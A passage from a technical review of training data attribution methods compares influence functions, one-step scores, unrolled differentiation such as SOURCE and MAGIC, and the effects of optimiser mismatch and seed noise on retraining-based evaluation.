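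A rough calculation shows how differently five training steps and the inverse Hessian treat curvature. For images scaled to unit length, the curvature of this loss is at most about ½ in any direction. At the learning rate of 0.1, five steps move the model only about 10% less along a direction with curvature ½ than along a flat one, so they are still almost entirely local and give nearly the same ranking as one step. The inverse Hessian, with the damping of 0.01 that Li and colleagues used for this comparison, can give a flat direction about 50 times the weight of a steep one. Further training on Concrete went up to 4,000 steps, which is enough for curvature to matter.

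Removing a CIFAR-10 image and giving it extra weight should have opposite effects on the query's loss, so the comparison reverses one of the signs. After the reversal, the signs agreed only 5% of the time, which means that both changes nearly always moved the loss in the same direction. The network had probably not converged, so optimising it again changed the loss in much the same way whichever image's weight had changed. If so, the CIFAR-10 rows for removal and extra weight mostly measure the effect of training longer, which Wei and colleagues subtract. These rows are weak evidence that removal and reweighting produce unrelated rankings in neural networks.

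Li and colleagues also tested how well an approximation works when the quantity it estimates stays fixed. For a single gradient step, they compared the first-order estimate with the exact change at step sizes from 0.01 to 1. The rankings stayed close for the logit but diverged for the query's loss and for the hard margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the others. In logistic regression, the first-order estimate of this margin is exact until a different wrong class has the highest logit, so the error comes from steps large enough to cause that change.

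For re-optimisation, they gave one image an extra weight between 0.00001 and 0.1, found the new optimum, and compared the change with the inverse-Hessian estimate. The two agreed less as the weight grew. Each of the 20,000 images has a weight of 0.00005 in the average loss, so the extra weight ranged from a fifth of a copy of the image to 2,000 copies. Removing an image changes its weight by one copy, which is near the small end of this range. The rankings on CIFAR-10 also became less accurate as the optimum moved further away.

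Methods that follow an example's effect through a recorded training run have similar limits. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), one such method estimates effects more accurately at lower learning rates and for examples used near the end of the run.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Li and colleagues distinguish approximation error, introduced earlier, from specification mismatch, in which two measures disagree because they refer to different quantities. The distance between a local score and retraining is the sum of the two:

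score − retraining effect = (score − exact local effect) + (exact local effect − retraining effect)

The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the specification mismatch. To separate them, an experimenter has to measure the exact local effect as well, by making the small change that the score describes:

| Score | Experiment that measures the exact local effect |
|---|---|
| One-step score | Take one gradient step on the example |
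| Influence function | Change the example's weight slightly and find the new optimum |
| Damped influence function | Do the same with a penalty on distance from the trained parameters |
| Score traced through a recorded run | Repeat that run with the example's weight changed |

If a score matches the effect of a little further training but that effect doesn't match retraining from scratch, a more accurate formula for the same local effect won't bring the score closer to retraining. One-step scores on Concrete and Energy are close to this case, since they agree well with a little further training and hardly at all with retraining from scratch.

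Some errors can't come from specification mismatch. The dot product does poorly in tail-patching, even though that test takes the same training step that the dot product estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed most of the influence function's error in logistic regression by correcting for leverage, so that error can't come from mismatch either.

Whether a one-step score's decline over further training counts as approximation error depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. It counts if someone uses the score to predict the effect of 500 more epochs. If they use it to predict the effect of one step, the score hasn't become less accurate, because the later measurements concern a different quantity. Comparing two scores doesn't settle the question either. Li and colleagues point out that if two methods estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one must be wrong, but we can't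 tell which from the disagreement alone.

Scores can prove very accurate when the retraining used to check them closely matches the original run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) traces the effects of training examples through one run, and checks the scores by resuming from a saved optimiser state with the data in the same order. For a model with 86 million parameters, one configuration gave an LDS of 0.96. The best influence functions typically reach about 0.5 when each retrained model is a new run, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because fixing the starting state and data order removes variation that a new run would include. The 0.96 is evidence that the approximation error is small for that run, but it doesn't show how well the scores would predict training from a new initialisation.

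When a language model is too large to retrain, experimenters can still measure a one-step score's approximation error by taking the single step. They have no comparable way to measure the score's specification mismatch with retraining, because that would require the retrained model.

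## How a small change grows or fades over a training run

A one-step score describes a single update, but skipping an update also changes the starting point of every later update. The resulting difference may fade, persist or grow before training ends. Unrolled differentiation estimates its final size by tracking it through the remaining updates.

### Following a difference through later updates

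Consider two training runs with the same minibatches and the same learning rate η. At step t, the first run has parameters θₜ and the second has θₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is small. Each run moves against its own gradient, so after the update the difference is

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η × [∇Lₜ(θₜ + δₜ) − ∇Lₜ(θₜ)]

where Lₜ is the average loss on minibatch t. The bracket is the change in the gradient over the distance δₜ. For a small difference it is approximately Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of Lₜ at θₜ. This gives

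δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) δₜ

Each later update multiplies the difference by another matrix of the same form, so after k updates

δₜ₊ₖ ≈ (I − ηHₜ₊ₖ₋₁) × … × (I − ηHₜ₊₁) × (I − ηHₜ) × δₜ

With one parameter, each matrix is just the number 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. These are the results for η = 0.1 when the curvature stays the same:

| Curvature h | Factor per update | Factor after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
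| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 13,800 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 13,800 |

Positive curvature shrinks the difference between the two runs, as in the earlier example where an effect of 0.3 faded to 0.0015. In a flat direction the difference persists. Where the loss curves downwards, the runs move further apart. The difference also grows in the last row, but there it grows because the curvature is so high that each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

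A neural network has directions of all these kinds, and they change as training moves the parameters. Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about −5 in their ResNet. With a learning rate of 0.01, a difference would double about every 14 updates while that curvature lasted.

We can also bound the growth. If the curvature along the way never exceeds M in absolute value, one update multiplies the length of the difference by at most 1 + ηM, and k updates multiply it by at most (1 + ηM)ᵏ. This bound grows exponentially with the number of updates, so it doesn't guarantee that two runs stay close, though they may separate more slowly than it allows. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that this divergence is the main limit on what influence functions can predict, and that it applies even when training is deterministic.

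### An exact derivative can miss the effect of removal

The product of matrices is a derivative, like an influence function, so it is exact only for a tiny change in a training example's weight. If the difference grows during training, removing even one example can be too large a change for the derivative to be informative.

Suppose a one-parameter model has loss ¼(θ² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1. Its curvature is 3θ² − 1, so the loss curves downwards near zero and upwards near each minimum. Suppose also that the first update, on an example z, moves θ from −0.001 to 0.001, and all later updates use this loss with η = 0.1. The run then ends at 1. Without z it would have ended at −1, so z changes the final parameter by 2.

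The factor per update starts at 1.1 and falls to 0.8 near the minimum. The product of the factors climbs to about 400 at step 69, then shrinks to less than a billionth by step 200. Multiplying it by the initial difference of 0.002 gives these estimates:

| Step | Estimated effect of z | True effect of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 69 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| 200 | Almost 0 | 2.00 |

A tiny change in the weight of z would leave the run on the same side of zero and heading for the same minimum, but removing z entirely puts the run on the other side. More accurate differentiation cannot fix the error in predicting the effect of removal, because the derivative is already exact at every step.

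### Leaving an example out of a recorded run

Methods that differentiate through a run need a reference to check against. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out supplies one: drop the example z from one recorded update, then replay the rest of the run with the same minibatches. The change in the query's loss is

ℓ(q; θ′) − ℓ(q; θˢ)

where θˢ is the original final model and θ′ is the final model of the replayed run.

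If the minibatch had b examples, dropping z at step t changes the next parameters by (η/b)∇ℓ(z; θₜ). Write P for the product of the matrices I − ηH over all later updates. To first order, the change in the query's loss is then

(η/b) ∇ℓ(q; θˢ) · P ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

If t is the last update, there is nothing to multiply, so P is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to a dot product of gradients, as in a one-step score. For an earlier update, P shrinks some parts of the example's gradient and enlarges others before the comparison with the query, whereas TracIn compares the gradients without P.

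This estimate is the core of SGD-influence, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. SGD-influence considers what happens when an example is removed from every update that would have used it, so an example seen in ten epochs is removed ten times, whereas trajectory-specific leave-one-out removes a single use. The two agree when training lasts one epoch. Over several epochs, the effect of removing every use is, to first order, the sum of the effects of removing each use separately.

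The practical method works backwards from the query's gradient at the final model, multiplying it by I − ηH for each update, from last to first. At each step, it takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each example in that minibatch. A single backward pass scores every training example for one query, but it needs the parameters from every step.

To save storage, Hara and colleagues also tried a version that goes back through only the last epoch. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) reports that this version also worked for finding harmful training data. Finding harmful data is a weaker test than predicting the effect of removal, since a cleaning method only has to rank harmful examples near the top. The shortcut also does not measure how an example affected the model early in training.

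### SOURCE: a few segments in place of every step

For a large model, storing every step and multiplying by every Hessian takes too much memory and compute. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature, the example's gradient and the learning rate as constant within each one.

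Take a segment of K updates with learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ. A difference that exists when the segment begins shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ηKσ). The example also creates new differences within the segment, each of which fades over the updates that remain. Adding these up multiplies the example's average gradient in that direction by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

which is close to 1/σ in steep directions and to ηK in flat ones. As in the least-squares analysis described earlier, damping of λ = 1/(ηK) gives almost the same weights. Here they are for η = 0.1 and K = 1,000, which makes λ = 0.01:

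| Curvature σ | SOURCE weight | Damped influence weight | Share left after another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 50 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

With one segment, then, SOURCE is approximately an influence function whose damping follows from the length of training.

With more segments, SOURCE can also represent training in stages, such as training on one dataset and then on another. To score an example from the first stage, SOURCE computes the example's effect at the end of that stage and shrinks it by the factor in the last column of the table. An ordinary influence function can't represent the order of the stages, so Bae, Lin and colleagues had to merge the two datasets to apply one.

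They compared the methods by LDS, using 100 random halves of each training set and at least five models per half. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE beat TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and a method based on internal representations on every task in the main comparison. With scores averaged over ten runs, it beat them on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was largest for models stopped after three epochs and models trained in two stages. For these models, SOURCE with one run usually beat the other methods with ten.

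SOURCE simplifies the real product by ignoring changes in curvature within a segment and assuming that the gradients and Hessians at different steps are statistically independent. It estimates an average over random data orders, so it doesn't use the exact step at which an example appeared. It also approximates the curvature with EK-FAC, which excludes negative values, so a difference in SOURCE can fade or persist but never grow.

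### Data value embedding: one backward pass for all queries

SGD-influence needs a separate backward pass for each query. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the calculation so that one pass works for all queries. The method, data value embedding, computes a vector for each use of a training example that estimates how that use changed the final parameters. Scoring a new query then takes only a dot product between the query's gradient and that vector.

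The algorithm, as described in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, keeps a matrix W that sums up how later updates alter a difference. At the final update W is zero. Moving backwards, the algorithm computes for each example in minibatch t, with gradient g,

embedding = η (I − W) g

and then updates the matrix for the step before:

new W = W + average over the minibatch of (embedding × gᵀ)

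Since I − W equals the product P, this is the formula for SGD-influence with the Hessian replaced by the average of ggᵀ over examples, where g is an example's gradient.

For a cross-entropy loss, the substitute matches the true curvature on average if the model's predicted probabilities are right, but the two can differ a great deal otherwise. With the squared-error loss ½(θ − y)², the true curvature is always 1, while the substitute is (θ − y)² and falls to zero as the model fits y, so a difference that should shrink would appear to persist. The substitute is also never negative, so it misses growth where the loss curves downwards.

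W is as large as the Hessian, so engineers first compress the gradients by random projection, which adds its own error.

### MAGIC and smooth training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates each update as the optimiser actually performed it, instead of approximating the curvature. Let f(w) be the query's loss after training with a weight wᵢ on each example i. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. MAGIC computes the derivative of f with respect to every weight. To predict how removing a set of examples changes f, it adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

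Differentiating backwards through a training run needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. For a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 updates, storing the parameters alone would take about 10 terabytes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, avoid storing them all by using an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recreates the rest by repeating parts of the run. It splits the run into k parts, then splits each part again when the backward pass reaches it. For 1,024 updates and k = 32, it stores roughly 64 states at a time and performs about three times as many training steps as a single run.

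An exact derivative is useful only if f is nearly a straight line between keeping an example and removing it. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives derivatives that are infinite or otherwise unhelpful. They measure the problem, which they call a lack of metasmoothness, with three training runs. Change the training set-up by a small amount h in some direction v, then by 2h, and compute

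S = |f(w + 2hv) − 2f(w + hv) + f(w)| / h²

S is zero when the three results lie on a straight line. In the example with two minima, starting points of −0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 lead to −1, 1 and 1, which makes S = 500,000. Starting points of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 all lead to 1, so S is zero. A smoothness test at one point can therefore miss a sharp change just beside it.

Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 by using wider layers, scaling down the final outputs, and moving batch normalisation (a rescaling of internal values) before the nonlinear functions. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The Adam optimiser also needs a small constant inside a square root, because the derivative of a square root becomes infinite at zero.

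With suitable training recipes, MAGIC's predictions are almost perfect. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the initialisation and data order fixed. The LDS was 0.96 for the ResNet-9, against about 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS for MAGIC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for fine-tuning a language model with 92 million parameters.

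These results show that a derivative through training can predict the effect of removing training data, although the example with two minima might have suggested otherwise. But the ResNet-9 run was short, with only 600 updates (12 epochs of 50,000 images in minibatches of 1,000), and both language models started from pretrained parameters. The comparison also somewhat favours MAGIC over older methods, since those methods estimate an average over possible runs and the test evaluates predictions for one particular run.

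The smoothness condition limits who can use the method. If someone has already trained a model with an unsuitable recipe, making the recipe smooth means training a different model. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the initialisation, but the scores then don't measure the influence of the data used in those first steps.

MAGIC also needs a backward pass for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by measuring weighted combinations of queries and reconstructing the individual scores from them. For 500 CIFAR-10 queries, their method reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 with all 500 passes. Using fewer passes therefore loses much of the accuracy that justified differentiating through training.

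### Errors from the optimiser and from the straight line

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify two main sources of error. The first is a mismatch between the attribution formula and the way the model was trained. The second remains even when the two match, because the formula assumes that the effect of removing data is linear. Numerical noise accounts for the small remaining error.

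The most important mismatch is that data value embedding and SGD-influence assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while most language models are trained with the AdamW optimiser. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the running average gives 10% of its weight to each new gradient, most of an example's gradient is applied in later updates. Removing the example also changes the average of squares, which changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues track a small change through the parameters and both averages together, which triples the size of the matrix W.

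They tested the corrected formula against trajectory-specific leave-one-out for two small networks on MNIST, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The table gives Spearman correlations for models trained with AdamW:

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
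| Convolutional network | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction improves the correlation in every row. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it roughly doubles the correlation for GPT-2 and quadruples it for the convolutional network. The relative gain can mislead, though, because at 10⁻³ the convolutional network's correlation rises sixfold but is still only 0.09.

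A reverse test confirms that it matters whether the formula matches the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with plain descent, the formula for plain descent did better than the AdamW formula at every learning rate, and the AdamW formula often did very badly. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the correlation was 0.707 with the plain descent formula and 0.047 with the AdamW formula.

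With the optimiser matched, nearly all the remaining error comes from the straight-line estimate of how the parameters change. Each update adds a small error, which later updates carry forward. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and having more updates left in the run adds more errors. Deng and colleagues saw both effects in the MNIST networks. Rankings of the examples within a minibatch were almost perfect near the end of the run, even at the highest of the three learning rates they compared.

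The GPT-2 results show the combined effect of run length and learning rate. Doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 blocks of text doubled the run from 48 updates to 96. This lowered the correlation for the AdamW formula from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵.

All of these runs are very short. The MNIST networks trained for 78 updates and Llama for 64, so the experiments show how the error begins to grow but not how large it becomes in an ordinary training run. Some of the highest correlations also come from models that barely trained. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the fully connected network's correlation reached 0.948, 78 AdamW updates move a typical parameter by less than about 0.0001. An estimate made near the starting point should work well when the parameters move so little.

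Deng and colleagues also derive a warning signal that needs no retraining. It adds up the estimated errors from each update, using quantities that are mostly already available in the attribution program. Its Spearman correlation with the true error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the MNIST networks. If the correlation holds for larger models, users could use the signal to identify which scores to distrust.

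### A full pretraining run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied MAGIC to a much longer run. They trained language models from scratch on web text and made-up arithmetic exercises, then attributed the loss on a type of two-step problem missing from the training data. One model had 86 million parameters and trained for 30,518 updates.

As the calculation moved backwards through that run, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update. Growth of 0.4% is invisible over one update and comes to about 50% over a hundred. Sustained over the whole run, it gives

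1.004³⁰⁵¹⁸ ≈ 10⁵³

The largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In the experiment, 44.7% of the scores for blocks of training text overflowed. The growth rate roughly accounts for this share. A derivative that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per update passes the 32-bit limit after about 17,800 backward steps, which leaves the earliest 42% of the run without usable scores.

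A wider number format could hold 10⁵³, but the scores would still not be meaningful, because removing a block of text cannot change the loss by anything like that much. A derivative that large means the loss changes steeply over tiny changes in the block's weight and must soon level off or turn back, so a straight-line extrapolation is little use for predicting the effect of removing the block completely.

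Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then limited the size of the running derivative at each step, which removed the overflow and left the trained model unchanged. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each estimate used only 12 retrained subsets, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.4 to 0.7, which excludes near-perfect prediction but not a moderate relationship. Limiting the derivative also makes it inexact, so the test can't show how well exact scores would have done.

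### Short windows

The same method worked on short parts of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues resumed training a 152-million-parameter model from each of four checkpoints for 100 updates, and applied the method to only those updates. They checked each 100-update window by removing 1% of its blocks in 48 different ways. The median LDS was 0.991 before the model could solve any of the test problems, 0.863 when it had just begun to solve them, 0.992 when it could solve about half, and 0.991 when it could solve most.

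The baseline score for the same blocks was the dot product of gradients at the start of the window. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 over six windows, while MAGIC's was between 0.57 and 0.99. After a hundred updates, this one-step score had almost no relation to the results of retraining. The length of the window may not be the only cause, because the dot product also ignores AdamW, and Deng and colleagues found that ignoring it makes attribution less accurate.

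Even so, the baseline ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, as most people would expect for a test of arithmetic. A plausible ranking is therefore weak evidence that the scores predict anything.

How long can a window be before the method fails? These are results for the 86-million-parameter model:

| Blocks per update | Updates | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
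| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

Accuracy falls as the windows get longer, but batch size and window length varied together. With a fixed amount of data, smaller batches mean more updates, and every window with 512 blocks per update lasted only 25 updates. Another window, with 64 blocks per update, had an LDS of 0.08, which could reflect noisier gradients, more updates or both. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did not run the smaller model for 100 updates with 512 blocks each, which would help separate the two effects. The larger model did well with those settings, so batch size may matter, but the difference could also come from the model.

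Accurate scores for a window of training can also miss the most important cause of what the model learns there. In another experiment, one model first trained on computer code and another on web text, and both then trained on arithmetic for the same 800 updates. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but those scores exclude the effect of the code because it came before the window began.

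### Influence that changes sign

An example can help a query at one stage of training and harm it at another. This can happen even when the curvature is constant. Suppose the query's output is a + b, and an update on z raises a by 0.3 and lowers b by 0.1. With η = 0.1, let the curvature be 1 for a and 0.01 for b. After k more updates on other data, the effect on the output is

0.3 × 0.9ᵏ − 0.1 × 0.999ᵏ

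This quantity starts at +0.2, crosses zero between the tenth and eleventh updates, and is −0.094 after 50. The helpful part of the update lay in a steep direction, where training on other examples soon undid it, while the harmful part lasted. A one-step score therefore has the wrong sign for the final model, as does every term that TracIn would record for an early use of z.

In neural networks, an example's influence can also change sign because its gradient depends on what the model has already learned. A picture of a dolphin may at first help a model recognise fish, by teaching it to separate sea animals from land animals. Once the model has learned that distinction, the same picture mainly teaches it to tell dolphins from fish, and may lower its score for "fish" on a similar image.

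*MathaMAGICal* lists such "stagewise sign flips" among the limits on agreement with retraining, citing *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). In its own measurements, the average scores for each kind of training data also changed sign between windows, but they were all small, so some of the changes may be noise. The mix of data among the most helpful 5% of blocks changed more clearly. Before the model could solve the problems, fully worked examples were 2.8 times as common in that group as in the window as a whole. By the last window this ratio had fallen to 1.4, while the ratio for web text had risen from 0.2 to 0.8.

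The size of the effects also depended on the stage of training. Removing 1% of the blocks changed the loss about 44 times as much in the first window as in the last. But the loss had fallen by a factor of about 600, so the effect grew from 0.08% of the loss to 1.1%. Whether the training data mattered more or less at the end therefore depends on whether one measures the absolute or the relative change in loss.

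### When removing data changes the data that follow

All of these methods hold the later minibatches fixed. That assumption can fail for a learner that collects or chooses its own data, because a different model would then see different examples.

Imagine a program that repeatedly shows one of two advertisements. A earns 6 each time it is shown, and B earns 5. The program estimates each ad's earnings as 7 until it has a record for that ad, then uses the average of that ad's records. It always shows the ad with the higher estimate, or A if they are equal. A fault records A's first earnings as 0. The program then switches to B and never returns to A, so after 100 rounds it has one record of A and 99 of B.

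To find the effect of the faulty record, we could delete it and replay the log:

| Procedure | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Valid records of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Delete the record, replay the same log | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignore the record, let the program choose again | 6 | 5 | 98 |

The replay leaves A at its initial estimate, because the log contains nothing else about A. A program that had ignored the faulty record would have tried A again, learned its true value and kept showing it. The faulty record mainly prevented the program from collecting 98 other records, which no calculation on the fixed log can recover.

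Language model training can have the same structure. Deng and colleagues study a procedure that draws a group of candidate examples at each step, scores them with the current model and trains on the best. Removing one example changes the model, which can change the later choices. Unrolled differentiation would miss this, since a tiny change in the example's weight usually doesn't affect which candidates are chosen, while removing the example entirely may replace several of them. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the results of its own actions, nearly all the later data can depend on the earlier data. Deng and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning.

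## How randomness in training affects the ground truth

Researchers check attribution scores against retraining, but retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model. Part of the gap between a score and a retraining result can therefore be noise in the retraining result, which a better score would not remove.

### Why two runs on the same data differ

A new seed changes both the initial parameters and the data order, but a much smaller change can also make two runs diverge if it comes early enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances at the start of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern for a disturbance of size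 10⁻⁷. After an early disturbance, the two final models made different predictions and had a loss barrier between them, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their parameters.

Leaving out a training example is also a disturbance, and usually a much larger one. With a learning rate of 0.1, minibatches of 100 and a gradient of length 1, the omission changes the parameters by 0.001 at the next step. If the omission comes early in training, the run may end at a different solution even with the same seed. The measured effect then combines the effect of the example's content with the effect any small disturbance would have had. Researchers usually separate the two by averaging over many seeds.

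Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this noise hides the effect of a single example. They used 150 training images from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10, and trained ten small networks with each image and ten without it. For every pair of training and test images they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference if removing the image had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. These are the averages over all pairs:

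| Data | Initial parameters vary | Only the data order varies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

The initial parameters caused more of the noise than the data order did. Larger models were also noisier. With only the data order varying, the MNIST average rose from 0.025 to 0.786 for a vision transformer. A well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 if no image had any effect, so the 0.692 suggests the test is too strict. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing settings than for counting real effects. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for pairs whose effect is large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

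### One example compared with half the data

Noise matters much more when the experimenter removes one example than when they remove half the data. Suppose the effects of n examples on a query add up and have standard deviation s. The results of single removals then vary by about s. A random half of the data contains each example with probability ½, so the total effect varies between halves by about s√n/2, which is about 112s for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

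The seed adds roughly the same amount of noise in both designs, so the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is about n/4 = 12,500 times higher when the subsets are random halves.

### One run, the average run and the range of runs

Suppose that removing an example changes a query's output by 3, 2, 0 and −1 under four different seeds. An engineer debugging the model trained with the first seed needs the effect under that seed, which is 3. Someone deciding whether to drop the example from future training runs needs the average, which is 1. If they plan to train only once, they may also want to know the range, −1 to 3.

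Ilyas and Engstrom separate the first two targets by splitting the error of a prediction, where the averages are over seeds:

average of (prediction − output)² = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term, because the second comes from the seed and is the same for every method. Fixing the initial parameters and data order makes the second term zero, so a method can in principle predict that run perfectly. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 comes from a test of this kind. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging such predictions over many seeds would also estimate the average effect well.

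Without averaging over runs, an accurate answer for one run may be wrong for the next. In *MathaMAGICal*, the rankings of training blocks did not transfer between seeds. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their seeds. The strength of the learned behaviour, measured with 20 test prompts, was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. Attribution scores based on gradient length beat chance on the first and third seeds, while scores based on gradient direction beat chance on the second and third. Someone who ran only the first seed would have concluded that direction carried no information.

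### How noise lowers the LDS

The LDS aims at the average effect over runs, but experimenters estimate that average from a few seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues calculated how much this lowers the score. Write F for a subset's average output over all possible seeds, and R for the number of seeds the experimenter trains. The observed average is F plus noise. If the noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged, but it raises the variance of the output:

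variance of the observed average = variance of F + (variance of the noise) / R

Correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations, so the extra variance pulls it towards zero:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the noise ratio, the variance from the seed divided by the variance of F across subsets. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904.

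Vary and colleagues estimated λ from large collections of retrained models, each trained on a random half of the data. They had 300 subsets with 40 seeds each for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For two language tasks they had 400 subsets with 20 seeds each: BERT on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles. The median λ over queries gives the highest correlation that a perfect attribution method could expect:

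| Task | Noise ratio λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

These limits are for Pearson correlation. The limits for the Spearman correlation used in the LDS are up to about 0.02 lower. One likely reason for the difference between tasks is that the CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters, while both language models started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint.

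The same formula shows how hard it is to measure the effect of removing a single example. If the signal is 12,500 times weaker, λ on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.43 to about 43,000, and a perfect method would have an expected correlation of 0.005 with one seed and 0.03 with 50. This rough estimate assumes that effects add up, that an image matters as much in the full dataset as in half of it, and that each removal uses its own seeds. Using the same seeds to train with and without the example cancels some of the noise if the two runs stay close together.

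### Correcting for the noise

An experimenter can estimate the noise variance from the disagreement between seeds on the same subset and subtract it from the total variance. Suppose the experimenter trains two models per subset, the variance of the two-seed averages across subsets is 2.0, and the variance between seeds within a subset is also 2.0. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.0, so the remaining 1.0 is signal. Correcting for the noise raises a measured correlation of 0.50 to 0.50 × √(2.0/1.0) = 0.71.

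On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds left less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds. Vary and colleagues also used two seeds to reconstruct the usual five-seed score as accurately as real five-seed averaging did, while retraining two to five times fewer models. The correction saves even more training when the aim is a noise-free score. According to their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as much training with plain averaging and four times as much with the correction.

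Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on the seed used to train the model. Averaging scores over several models reduces this noise in the same way, which probably explains much of the benefit that Wang and colleagues found for ASTRA. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large group of models from the scores of only two models.

Using few subsets also biases the LDS. With normally distributed data and a true Spearman correlation of 0.5, the estimate from ten subsets averages about 0.46. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a standard formula, and on CIFAR-10 they found that estimates from 32 subsets with the formula were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

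### Leave-one-out with enough seeds

Two experiments show that scores can predict the effects of single removals when there are enough seeds. The first is the leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* described earlier, with 50 removals, 50 seeds and 2,550 GPT2-small runs. Each removed sequence was left out of its minibatch without being replaced, so that minibatch shrank from eight sequences to seven and all later minibatches stayed the same. *LoRIF* then averaged both the measured effects and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds.

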